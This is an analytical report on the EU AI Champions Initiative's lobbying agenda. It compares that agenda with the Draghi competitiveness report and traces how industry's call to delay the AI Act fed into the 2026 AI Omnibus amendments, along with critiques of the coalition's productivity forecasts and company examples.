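# The EU AI Champions Initiative's policy agenda: simpler rules, faster AI adoption, capital and compute

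## The initiative, its demands and the Draghi report

The EU AI Champions Initiative is a coalition of European companies that campaigns to change European Union policy on artificial intelligence (AI). General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads it. The coalition wants simpler digital rules, faster use of AI in established industries, deeper capital markets and more computing capacity in Europe. It drew the most attention in July 2025, when it published an open letter asking the European Commission, the EU's executive, to delay the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, by two years.

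The agenda is older and broader than the letter. Much of it goes back to *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report that the Commission requested from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy. The initiative's members cite him as an authority, so it matters where they agree and disagree with him.

### Members, leadership and interests

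The initiative began with more than 60 companies on 10 February 2025, as Eunews' *EU AI Champions* (2025) reported that day. It started during the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and companies hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. According to Isalia Stieffatre's *60 major companies join forces to help European AI take off*, the founding members ranged from Airbus, L'Oréal, Mercedes and Siemens to Spotify and Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models. They presented the alliance at the Elysée Palace to Macron, 15 other heads of state or government and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen.

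The EU AI Champions Initiative has since grown to more than 110 supporting organisations. It says they have a combined stock-market value of more than $3 trillion and provide more than 3.7 million jobs in Europe. Organisations apply through a web form, and the organising team decides which ones to list.

Jeannette zu Fürstenberg signed the mission statement on the coalition's behalf. She runs General Catalyst's European business, and her profile on the firm's website, *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, mentions "various lobbying efforts" and a part in the debate on the AI Act. She also sits on the boards of Mistral and Helsing, a German defence company that builds AI-based weapons and software.

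General Catalyst owns shares in Mistral and Helsing and stands to gain if the EU adopts the agenda. It co-led a €600 million funding round for Mistral, announced in its *Tripling down on Mistral AI*. In September 2026 it joined a €3 billion round that valued Mistral at €21 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI’s €3 Billion Series* (2026). It also led a €209 million round for Helsing, described in its *Our Investment in Helsing*, and later joined a $1.8 billion round at a valuation of $18 billion. The law firm White & Case advised on the later Helsing round. In General Catalyst's *From La Famiglia to GC Famiglia* (2025), zu Fürstenberg wrote that the firm's portfolio includes "the most valuable AI companies in Europe". Her list of achievements includes both the investments and organising "a movement for Europe to lead in AI".

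The same companies appear throughout General Catalyst's *An ambitious agenda for European AI* (2025), which was published with the launch in February 2025. It is still the fullest account of what the coalition wants. Several of its short "spotlights" on promising uses of AI feature companies that General Catalyst part-owns: Mistral, Helsing, the engineering software firm PhysicsX and the vehicle software firm Applied Intuition. The spotlight on a partnership between Helsing and Mistral praises both as pioneers but does not mention that General Catalyst has invested in both. The firm also invests outside Europe, and the World Economic Forum's *General Catalyst* profile lists Anthropic, an American competitor of Mistral, among its notable investments.

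None of this makes the argument wrong, and Airbus and Siemens, which are mainly buyers of AI, backed the same programme. But General Catalyst calls nearly all its policy claims "findings", and these come largely from talks with the leaders of more than 60 organisations, many of them members of the coalition and some of them companies in the firm's own portfolio. The findings are good evidence of what these companies want, but weaker evidence of what holds European AI back.

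### The reasoning of the February 2025 report

Zu Fürstenberg and her co-authors start from Europe's failure in the consumer internet, which rewarded companies that grew quickly in one large, uniform market. American and Chinese companies had such a market at home, while a European start-up met a new language and culture at every border. The winners then built huge computing systems for their own needs, rented them to other businesses as cloud services and made it hard for those customers to leave. Europe ended up buying these services. General Catalyst adds that Europeans came to believe they had already "missed the boat" and turned to regulating technology that others had made.

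On this account, AI gives Europe a second chance. The price of running a model had fallen more than a hundredfold in two years, and several companies were releasing capable models for free under permissive licences, so an early lead in spending need not last. AI systems also work across languages, which makes Europe's fragmented market less of a handicap. They can read paper records and disconnected databases, so a company with outdated IT might skip a stage of modernisation. Most important for the coalition, Europe's manufacturers, drug companies and aerospace firms hold specialised data from the physical world. General Catalyst concludes that Europe should aim to lead in applied AI, meaning AI built into existing industries, and accept that it "cannot compete in every domain".

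This argument relies heavily on the claim about falling costs, which is open to doubt. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, describes a market in which a few American firms control computing power, data and the routes to customers. Most leading AI start-ups have had to make deals with these firms for computing capacity, and Germany's Aleph Alpha has moved away from training its own models. If this is right, European industry could adopt AI quickly and still send much of the profit abroad, as happened with cloud computing. General Catalyst itself seems undecided. It argues that heavy spending on infrastructure gives no lasting advantage, but also calls access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, "a key enabler".

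General Catalyst links AI adoption to growth through Draghi's projection that Europe's workforce will shrink by nearly 2 million people a year until 2040. Output can then rise only if each worker produces more, and AI would supply that increase. The report cites a forecast of up to 3% a year in added productivity.

What should happen first? General Catalyst names four conditions:

- a single market in which a company complies with one set of rules instead of 27;
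- governments that commit large procurement budgets to young AI companies and so become their "anchor" customers;
- start-ups and established companies that open their data and technology to each other;
- joint planning of energy, networks and data centres.

Each condition depends on the others, and the report says the EU should move first. It argues that a "strong, unified policy signal" would give businesses the confidence to invest, and that capital and talent would follow. The whole lobbying campaign depends on this claim, but the policy chapter supports it only with interviews in which companies said that legal uncertainty makes them hesitate. The chapter does not estimate how much investment the uncertainty holds back, or how it compares with the other obstacles the same companies named, such as slow grid connections and scarce chips.

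### The AI Act and the five recommendations

The signal General Catalyst has in mind mainly concerns the AI Act, which Raluca Csernatoni (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. The Act sets duties according to how risky a use is. It bans a few practices and leaves most everyday software alone. The heaviest duties fall on high-risk AI systems, which either have sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring or credit, or are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates. The provider, who develops such a system and places it on the market, must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, has fewer duties. Companies can meet the requirements by following harmonised standards, technical documents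 from the European standards bodies that give them a legal presumption of compliance. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. Providers of these models must supply documentation, and they have extra safety duties for the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by the amount of computing used to train them.

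General Catalyst makes five recommendations to the Commission.

1. **Regulatory clarity.** Simplify and harmonise the EU's technology laws. Tell companies early which systems count as high-risk and when a company is a provider or a deployer. Enforce the AI Act in the same way in every member state, and concentrate oversight on particular applications, with only documentation duties for those who build the underlying models.
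2. **Data sharing.** Create common frameworks for pooling data within an industry. The example is health care, where companies now move their algorithms from hospital to hospital because they cannot bring patient data together in one place.
3. **Investment and adoption.** Reduce the risk for banks and venture capital funds that finance fast-growing AI companies, link AI policy to the reform of capital markets, and simplify work permits for skilled foreigners.
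4. **Infrastructure.** Develop common designs for data centres, energy management and networks, with support from existing EU funds and public-private partnerships.
5. **Public understanding and skills.** Run an EU-wide campaign that builds trust in AI made in the EU, and expand training for workers and executives.

The chapter announces "six key areas" but gives five. The sixth may have been lost in editing. The report combines simplifying regulation and harmonising technology laws, which General Catalyst's launch statement, *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’ to Unlock Europe’s Full Potential in* (2025), treats as separate items. General Catalyst also promised a white paper with technical analysis and fuller recommendations. As of July 2026, the initiative's website offered the February report and the July 2025 letter, but no white paper. The letter's signatories wrote that they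 had "developed detailed proposals" but did not set them out.

The coalition's recommendations are fairly general and do not name the articles of the AI Act it would change. Its complaints are more precise. One is that the AI Act requires high-quality training data, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes. A company may need data to comply with the AI Act but have no clear permission to use it under the GDPR.

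### Draghi's diagnosis

Draghi had made a similar complaint five months earlier as part of a much larger argument. The Commission requested his report in September 2023 and published it in two parts on 9 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The Draghi report on EU competitiveness*. Part A sets out the strategy and Part B the detailed proposals.

Draghi's central finding is that technology accounts for most of the productivity gap between the EU and the United States. He writes that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies are European. No EU company built from scratch in the last fifty years has a stock-market value above €100 billion, while all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion emerged in that period. European companies spent €270 billion less on research and innovation than American ones in 2021, and car makers were the biggest spenders in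 Europe, as they had been for twenty years. Close to 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad.

Regulation is one of several causes Draghi gives. In a passage reproduced in Patrick Collison's *Draghi on Europe*, he counts "around 100 tech-focused laws and over 270 regulators" active in digital networks. He objects that many EU laws prescribe business practices in advance to prevent possible harm, citing the AI Act's additional requirements for general-purpose models above a computing threshold. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he writes that the ambitions of the AI Act and the GDPR are praiseworthy but warns that complexity and overlaps could hold back AI in European industry. He was blunter in remarks quoted in ANSA's *Reversing course or resigning to a* (2024), saying that with such legislation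 "we are killing our companies".

The counts of regulators and laws became famous, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The figure for regulators comes from Cullen International's *Draghi competitiveness report* (2024) and covers agencies that oversee digital networks across all the member states. There are about ten per country, and most of them have work other than AI. The number of laws does not measure their cost, because a single EU law can replace 27 national ones and make the market less fragmented.

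Most of Draghi's remedies require money, and he estimates that the EU needs extra investment of €750–800 billion a year, or 4–5% of its economic output. The Marshall Plan came to 1–2%. Part of the money should come from private savings through the Capital Markets Union, the long-running project to merge Europe's national capital markets. But Draghi says the private sector cannot finance most of the investment without public support, and that some joint funding "will be necessary". He proposes that the EU continue to issue common debt, and argues that a common safe asset, in effect a European government bond, would also make the Capital Markets Union easier to complete, as Agence Europe reported.

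For AI, Draghi wanted a "Vertical AI Priorities Plan", under which developers of generative AI would work with leading companies in sectors such as cars, manufacturing and telecoms. The AI Now Institute points to a clause that would have shielded this cooperation from EU antitrust enforcement. According to the Council of the European Union's summary, he also called for more computing capacity within the EU and more control over cloud services. LexisNexis' *Draghi report urges EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2024) lists two further proposals from the report, a new law on cloud and AI development and regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

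### What the initiative took and what it left

| Subject | Draghi, September 2024 | General Catalyst, February 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | "Around 100" technology laws, over 270 regulators | "More than 100" technology laws, 27 compliance regimes | Borrowed and rounded up |
| AI Act and GDPR | Simpler rules, uniform application of the GDPR, no overlaps, sandboxes | The same complaint, plus unclear risk classes and unclear roles | Sharpened |
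| General-purpose models | Criticism of extra duties above a computing threshold | Documentation duties for model providers, risk-based oversight of applications | Sharpened |
| Delay to the AI Act | No | No | Came with the July 2025 letter |
| AI in industry | Sector plans with protection from antitrust enforcement | Partnerships, data pools, "guarantees" on competition concerns | Borrowed, softer on antitrust |
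| Capital markets | Capital Markets Union as one part of a plan for the whole economy | Capital Markets Union, with risk relief for those who finance AI companies | Narrowed |
| Joint EU borrowing | Yes, with a common safe asset | No | Left out |
| Computing capacity | More domestic capacity, control over cloud services, a new law | Access to chips, faster permits, common designs | Borrowed, more practical |
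| Skills | Adult education and training for all | Training, plus a campaign for AI made in the EU | Campaign added |

Joint borrowing is the largest omission. General Catalyst asks for public money that reaches companies directly, through government contracts, EU funding programmes and measures that absorb investors' risk, but does not address how the EU should pay for investment on the scale Draghi describes. This may have been prudence, since common debt divides the member states and, according to Agence Europe, von der Leyen herself avoided the subject when journalists asked about it. Still, a reader who knew Draghi only through the initiative would take him for a deregulator with an interest in capital markets, and would miss his view that private capital cannot finance most of the investment.

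The two documents also differ, less openly, on European industry. Draghi sees the dominance of car makers and other mature industries as a symptom of the problem, and writes that Europe is stuck in "middle technologies". General Catalyst sees the same companies as Europe's main advantage, because they own the data and factories where AI could be useful. These positions are partly compatible, since Draghi also wants existing industries to use AI. But if the productivity gap comes mainly from Europe's lack of technology companies, putting AI into its existing companies would close only part of it.

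Draghi moved towards the coalition's position on the AI Act. Neither Draghi in 2024 nor General Catalyst in February 2025 proposed postponing the law. The initiative's members did so in July 2025, and Draghi called for a narrower pause that September, a year after his report. The companies wanted to postpone the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Euronews (2025) reported that Draghi asked to pause only the high-risk rules and said the codes of practice for general-purpose models had "clarified responsibilities".

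## Simplifying the rules: the case against the AI Act and what became law

When General Catalyst published its report in February 2025, most of the AI Act did not yet apply. The bans on a few practices had taken effect on 2 February. Duties for general-purpose models were to apply from August 2025, duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027. The firm's complaints were therefore mostly about the effects companies expected the law to have on them.

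The main complaint is that companies do not know which rules apply to them. Small firms could not tell whether regulators would class their product as high-risk, which left them without a clear plan to show customers and investors. Some delayed their products, while others went ahead at legal risk. Large companies adopting AI struggled to tell whether they were providers or only deployers. General Catalyst also objects to overlapping laws, such as the AI Act and the GDPR, which have conflicting requirements for training data. Because member states choose their own supervisory authorities, penalties and inspection methods, a start-up expanding across Europe may face 27 versions of each.

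General Catalyst proposes documentation duties for model developers and closer oversight of risky applications, and the Act already comes close to this. Its high-risk duties depend on how a system is used, and most developers of general-purpose models mainly have to provide documentation and have a copyright policy. The proposal would remove the extra safety duties for the most powerful models, but these duties are hardly the "blanket restrictions" that General Catalyst warns against.

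Focusing the rules on applications could also create difficulties for the coalition's industrial members. According to BMW, a company that adapts a general-purpose model can end up with duties that only the original developer can fulfil (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*). This will happen more often if the developer is required to do less.

General Catalyst sees regulation as a benefit as well as a burden. Elsewhere in the report, it argues that the trust created by European rules can be "a strategic advantage" in finance, health care and energy, and its proposed public campaign would promote EU-made AI as safe and compliant with European values. That pitch depends on rules that companies have to follow, but five months later the coalition asked the Commission to postpone them.

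### The July 2025 letter and the replies

The EU AI Champions Initiative published its open letter to von der Leyen on 3 July 2025. The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" to postpone duties that were already law but did not yet apply. They wanted it to cover general-purpose models, whose duties would start within a month, as well as high-risk systems. They argued that companies still lacked the guidelines and standards that explain how to comply, including a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. They also argued that a pause would leave time to simplify the rules.

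In *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, Kroet (2025) put the signatories at more than 40 companies. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* put them at nearly 50 chief executives. The list on the initiative's website now has 58 names, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral, Philips and TotalEnergies. Five of the 58 signed for trade associations. Kroet also named Siemens, but the list includes only Siemens Energy, a separate company.

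Siemens' chief executive, Roland Busch, told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that he had refused to sign a letter asking for a delay because it did not go far enough, according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*. It is unclear from Techzine's wording whether he meant the initiative's letter or another one backed by Google and Meta. Busch mainly criticised data law, calling the Data Act, which governs how companies share data, "toxic" for digital business models. Christian Klein, the head of SAP, agreed that the EU should reform its data rules before investing in data centres. Both men also signed a call, covered in heise's *Wake-up call from industry*, for a "radical simplification" of digital regulation.

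The Commission rejected the letter's request within a day. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 4 July that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", according to IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals. But he did not rule out a later start for the code of practice, and another spokesperson said that all options remained open for a planned package of simpler digital rules.

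On 9 July more than 40 civil society groups, including Amnesty International and the consumer organisation BEUC, wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay. In 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), they argued that nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was necessary. They also feared that a pause would lead to a rewrite. An earlier simplification package, they wrote, had begun with limited aims but ended up substantially weakening the EU's corporate sustainability rules. The initiative's signatories had named "further simplification" as one purpose of the pause, which gave the groups grounds for this fear.

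Draghi backed part of the companies' demand in a speech on 16 September (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He called the AI Act "another source of uncertainty" but said that its first rules had "landed without major complications". He wanted to pause only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks". That condition is hard to meet because many drawbacks of a rule appear only once companies have to follow it. He also wanted regulators to judge AI models mainly after release, by the risks they had demonstrated. This would change the Act far more than a delay would, because the high-risk duties apply before a product reaches the market. His only figure for the cost of regulation was for the GDPR, which he said had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with American ones.

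### What the Act costs companies

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a month before Draghi published his report, so it cannot have caused the productivity gap or the shortage of large technology companies he described. The high-risk rules did not yet apply when the coalition wrote its letter, so no company had been fined for breaking them. If those rules were already doing harm, it was because companies were spending money to prepare for them or holding back investment out of uncertainty.

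Forecasts of the eventual cost vary widely. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Commission's impact assessment put the extra cost at 6–10% of the investment in a high-risk system, including the cost of proving compliance. A study the Commission had ordered put it as high as 17%. Both figures are for the original proposal, not the final law. The actual burden could be lower, because companies already meet some of the requirements and pay many of the costs only once.

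The same impact assessment put the maximum cost for companies at €10,000, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. If that sum corresponds to the 6–10%, the Commission assumed a system that cost roughly €100,000–170,000 to develop, which is little for a car maker or an aerospace company. In 2025 Commission staff conceded that several of their estimates could be too low.

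DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, estimates the cost for the whole economy at €3.3 billion a year. The figure appears in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues for postponement. The association puts the cost of EU cybersecurity laws at €60.2 billion, about eighteen times as much. The Commission expected a delay to the high-risk rules to save much less, between €68 million and €204 million a year in administrative costs. None of these estimates includes investment that companies abandoned because they were unsure of the law, which is the harm the initiative stresses most.

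Hacker and colleagues offer the best evidence on that harm. They held 15 interviews with companies, associations and civil society groups in September and October 2025, as well as a workshop. Some companies were avoiding high-risk products. Others described longer development times, hesitant customers and sceptical investors. The digital bank N26 said that the Act's conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before sale, overlapped by about 90% with risk-management rules it already followed. Yet most interviewees supported the Act's aims, and SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones.

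Fifteen interviews can show how uncertainty slows companies down, but not how often this happens or how much it reduces investment. The study also has ties to the campaign. The German AI Association supported the study, and Robert Kilian, who co-wrote it, signed the July letter on the association's behalf. The association then cited the study in KIBV (2026), its position paper on the proposed changes to the Act.

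### The missing standards

The best argument for a delay was that the harmonised standards, which offer companies the safest way to show compliance, were not ready. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC was still drafting them in 2025, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025). Until it finished, a company had to decide for itself what level of accuracy or robustness was adequate, and might have to redo the work once the standard appeared.

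Many member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the Act either. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, told Hacker and colleagues that her firm did not know how it would be audited, and that she was unsure which preparations to make now and which to postpone. EU legislators later accepted this argument. In the preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they blame delays in standards and national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

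Civil society groups replied that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, told Hacker and colleagues that it was "hypocritical" to cause delays and then use them to reopen the debate. The charge is fair against companies that helped draft the standards, but less fair to a small software firm that had no part in them. It also does not account for the missing national authorities, which were the responsibility of governments.

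Still, late standards justify waiting only until the standards exist, which could take more or less than two years. They do not justify delaying the duties for general-purpose models, for which the Commission had planned a code of practice. Draghi noted in his speech that most major developers had signed that code by September 2025.

### From proposal to law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that would delay the high-risk duties. It had ruled out a delay in July. The duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar aids were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they would begin twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028. The civil society groups had asked for a full impact assessment of any change. The Commission did not carry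 one out because it considered the amendments "technical in nature", Niestadt writes.

Industry wanted a delay but disagreed about how to set the new dates. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted to keep the dates linked to the standards. CCIA Europe, whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, preferred fixed dates. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates. Companies can plan for these more easily, but if the standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will again face a deadline without them.

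The harder dispute was about products that EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery and medical devices. Several business groups wanted to regulate AI in these products through the safety laws alone. *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung*, an open letter of 11 March 2026, warned that this would fragment the rules and create new legal uncertainty. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the disagreement delayed a deal due in late April. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that took only machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* attributes the new deadlines to the late standards.

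Parliament voted for the text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). That was six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses would otherwise have begun.

| Subject | What the initiative wanted | What became law |
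|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | Two-year delay from 2 August 2026 | 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Two-year delay, by implication from 2 August 2027 | 12 months, to 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Two-year delay from 2 August 2025 | No delay |
| Risk categories | Clear guidance, well in advance | Narrower definition of a "safety component" |
| Overlap with product laws | Fewer duplicate or contradictory duties | Separate rules for machinery; Commission to limit duplicate duties elsewhere |
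| GDPR and training data | An end to the conflict between the two laws | Wider permission to use sensitive data against bias, no general exemption for training |
| Enforcement | The same in every member state | More central supervision for some systems |
| Simplification by company size | For small and large companies alike | Simpler documentation for small and some mid-sized companies |
| New prohibitions | None | Two, from 2 December 2026 |

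The change to "safety components" addresses part of General Catalyst's complaint about unclear categories. AI used in a product only for convenience or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties companies can skip because a product law already protects people equally well.

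Enforcement became somewhat more centralized. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company developed both, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems. Large companies gained less from the simpler paperwork. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it is open only to firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

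The new prohibitions cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They apply to systems made for this purpose and to general image generators that lack adequate safeguards. Parliament added them during the negotiations, so a law meant to lighten the burden on companies also gave some of them new obligations.

### A hiring tool under the new dates

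Suppose a company develops software that ranks job applicants, one of the Act's high-risk uses, and launches it in March 2027. Under the original dates, the company would have had to meet all of a provider's high-risk duties before the launch, but now it can start selling without meeting any of them.

The company does not have to comply in December 2027 either. Under the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk duties apply to tools already on the market only if their design changes significantly after that date. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private employer could keep using an unchanged tool indefinitely. The original Act contained a similar exception with an earlier cut-off, so tools launched during the 16-month delay may now never come under the high-risk rules. How many remain exempt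 depends on whether regulators treat retraining, or a switch to a new underlying model, as a significant change.

The company might also want to check whether its tool disadvantages applicants from an ethnic minority. The amended Act allows it to use data on ethnicity for this check if no other data, such as artificial records, would be enough. It must protect the data and delete them afterwards. Employers who use the tool can now do the same. But the company gains no new right to train its software on old job applications that employers collected for another purpose, which was the kind of reuse General Catalyst had in mind.

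Empion, a real company in this field, had less need of a delay. Its head of research, Maria Zerhusen, told Hacker and colleagues that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that the company had started preparing early. She said customers were nervous about using AI but were still signing contracts. She was troubled that companies that took the law seriously were paying for compliance while others ignored it, because no authority was enforcing it yet. The postponement prolongs that disadvantage for the companies that comply.

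### How much the letter changed

Others also asked for a delay, some of them before the initiative did. IAPP reports that Poland suggested a pause at a meeting of EU ministers in early June 2025, and that the Czech Republic called for a delay of at least two years. American technology companies were lobbying through CCIA Europe for a more lenient start. In September, Draghi also supported a delay. In the consultations before the AI Omnibus, companies and public authorities complained about missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legislators cited both problems as the reasons for the new dates.

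The letter's most ambitious demand, a delay to the rules for general-purpose models, failed. The high-risk duties were postponed, but governments and trade associations shared that demand, and the late standards made it hard to refuse. The well-known names on the letter may have made a delay easier to defend politically, but some postponement would probably have come without them.

The changes to data law that Busch and Klein wanted are in a separate legislative process. Alongside the AI Omnibus, the Commission proposed a second omnibus on the GDPR, other data laws and cybersecurity, which deals more directly with the reuse of personal data. It was still a proposal in March 2026, and the AI Omnibus became law in July without it. The Commission is also reviewing the combined effect of all its digital laws in a "fitness check", whose public consultation closed on 11 March 2026.

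## Speeding up the use of AI in industry

The coalition wants simpler rules mainly so that AI spreads faster through Europe's factories, hospitals and offices. General Catalyst expects this to happen through a "flywheel", in which each success makes the next one easier. An established company gives a start-up access to its data, expertise and customers, and the start-up supplies the technology. Both commit to using the result at scale instead of stopping at a pilot project. The established company becomes more competitive, and the start-up has a product it can sell elsewhere.

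Governments would start the process as anchor customers. General Catalyst argues that large government contracts in areas such as defence, health care and energy would bring in revenue, show private buyers that the technology works and persuade investors to finance expansion. It says governments should concentrate on these contracts rather than on small innovation programmes or on raising early-stage investment, which it considers already close to American levels in Europe.

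The model is most convincing in defence, where governments are the main customers. Companies in other industries can infer less from a public order. A car maker, for example, learns little about software for its assembly line from a ministry's decision to buy a chatbot. Governments would also have to decide which start-ups deserve the contracts, and several candidates are in General Catalyst's own portfolio. Established companies have a reason to hesitate, since a start-up that learns from their data may sell the improved product to their competitors. General Catalyst wants "robust incentives and guarantees" to address such worries but does not describe them.

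### Data, work permits and skills

The most concrete supporting demand concerns patient data. France and some other countries have national health data programmes, but General Catalyst objects that the EU has no common system for sharing anonymised records that follow patients over many years. It gives the example of diabetes, where early treatment improves patients' health and lowers costs. It calls the workaround of moving algorithms between hospitals inefficient and perhaps unworkable for smaller firms.

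That workaround keeps the records inside the hospital, an advantage General Catalyst does not mention. In January 2025, weeks before the February report, the Council adopted a regulation creating the European Health Data Space, which will let companies apply to use health records for research and for training algorithms inside secure computing environments. But most of those provisions apply only from March 2029, so the complaint is still fair about what companies can do today.

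The EU can simplify work permits, as General Catalyst asks, but national governments decide how many workers from outside the EU they admit.

The proposed information campaign would provide training and promote EU-made AI. The promotion comes close to advertising for the coalition's members, and it would do little for adoption in industry, where managers and engineers choose the software.

### The 3% forecast

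General Catalyst cites a forecast of up to 3% a year through 2030 from the consultancy McKinsey. An exhibit in the same report shows how the forecast depends on how much work companies automate and how much of the time saved their employees spend on other productive work. The table compounds McKinsey's annual rates over five years and adds an estimate from *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity*, by International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Misch, Park and colleagues (2024).

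| Scenario | Automation adoption | Freed time put to other work | Growth per year | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, fast adoption | 27% | 100% | Up to 3.1% | Up to 16.5% |
| McKinsey, fast adoption | 27% | 80% | Up to 2.5% | Up to 13.1% |
| McKinsey, late adoption | 2% | 100% | Up to 0.3% | Up to 1.5% |
| McKinsey, late adoption | 2% | 80% | Up to 0.2% | Up to 1.0% |
| Misch and colleagues | Not comparable | Not comparable | About 0.2% | About 1% |

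Wasting a fifth of the freed time lowers growth in the fast case by about a fifth, while late adoption lowers it by about nine-tenths. If growth rises evenly between the fast and late cases, adoption halfway between them would give about 1.7% a year. The 3% is therefore close to the best outcome McKinsey considered, and it assumes the rapid adoption that the coalition is campaigning for. It shows how much growth Europe could lose by adopting AI slowly, but it is not a prediction. General Catalyst's text leaves out the late case and credits the growth to generative AI alone, while the exhibit refers to AI and automation more broadly.

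The IMF estimate is close to McKinsey's late case. The two are not fully comparable, because the IMF economists measure total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital combined. McKinsey measures labour productivity, which also rises when companies buy more equipment. This explains some of the fifteenfold gap between the IMF estimate and McKinsey's fast case, but hardly all of it. Both forecasts date from 2024, however, and AI has improved so much since then that the IMF's may prove too low.

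The IMF economists do give the coalition some support. Misch and colleagues calculate that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together reduce Europe's gains by over 30%. They assume, without measuring it, that the rules halve exposure to AI in the work they affect. Even then, the loss would be about 0.3% of productivity over five years. In a later article, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) put the five-year gain at about 1.1% and argued that larger gains depend on a deeper single market and on rules that adapt as the technology changes.

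General Catalyst's monetary figures contain errors. The text gives a gain of more than €575 billion "each year", while the exhibit shows $575.1 billion by 2030, for 16 Western European countries that include the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland. At the exchange rate of February 2025, the wrong currency adds only about €20 billion. The timing error matters more, because the exhibit shows Europe reaching this sum in 2030, not gaining it every year until then. General Catalyst also reports that large companies expect two to three times as much value from AI as from cloud computing, and it puts the value of cloud computing at €2.8 trillion by 2030. But €575 billion a year for five years comes to €2.9 trillion, which is about the same as the cloud figure rather than two to three times as much.

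The exhibit also fits poorly with the coalition's view that industrial data is Europe's great advantage. Advanced manufacturing accounts for about 9% of the $575.1 billion, roughly half the share of consumer goods and retail.

The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, attributes about 12% of the rise in EU companies' productivity since 2019 to AI. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, found that higher AI use went together with higher labour productivity, most strongly for image recognition and process automation. The causation may also run the other way, since companies that are doing well can afford more new technology.

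### The company examples and the Berlin partnerships

General Catalyst illustrates its case with about 30 company examples. In one, the French aerospace manufacturer Safran uses software from the start-up Pelico to spot missing parts early and reorganise production around them. According to the report, team productivity rose by 80%, part shortages fell by 73% and on-time deliveries rose by 15%.

The report gives no source for these numbers and does not mention who measured them, over what period or in how many factories. It does not define "team productivity" either. General Catalyst thanks Pelico, but not Safran, for contributing to the report, so the figures may well come from the company selling the software. Without a comparison with similar factories that did not use the software, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from AI. Suppliers might have recovered from earlier shortages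 anyway, or Safran might have hired more planners.

Other examples have the same weakness. Renault's automated warehouse prepares orders in 20 minutes instead of two hours, but it also has 191 new robots, so the improvement cannot all be credited to AI. The image-editing company Photoroom cites a 236% increase in order value at a customer it does not name. The health insurer Alan gives more detail about its study of over 1,500 conversations with its medical chatbot, in which doctors rated 95% of the chatbot's interactions "good" or "excellent". However, the study assessed the chatbot's answers, not patients' health. Several other entries describe plans. For example, Helsing and the satellite company Loft Orbital promised to make military operations ten times as fast by 2026. The examples show that large European companies are willing to try AI, but they are poor evidence for a forecast about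 the whole economy.

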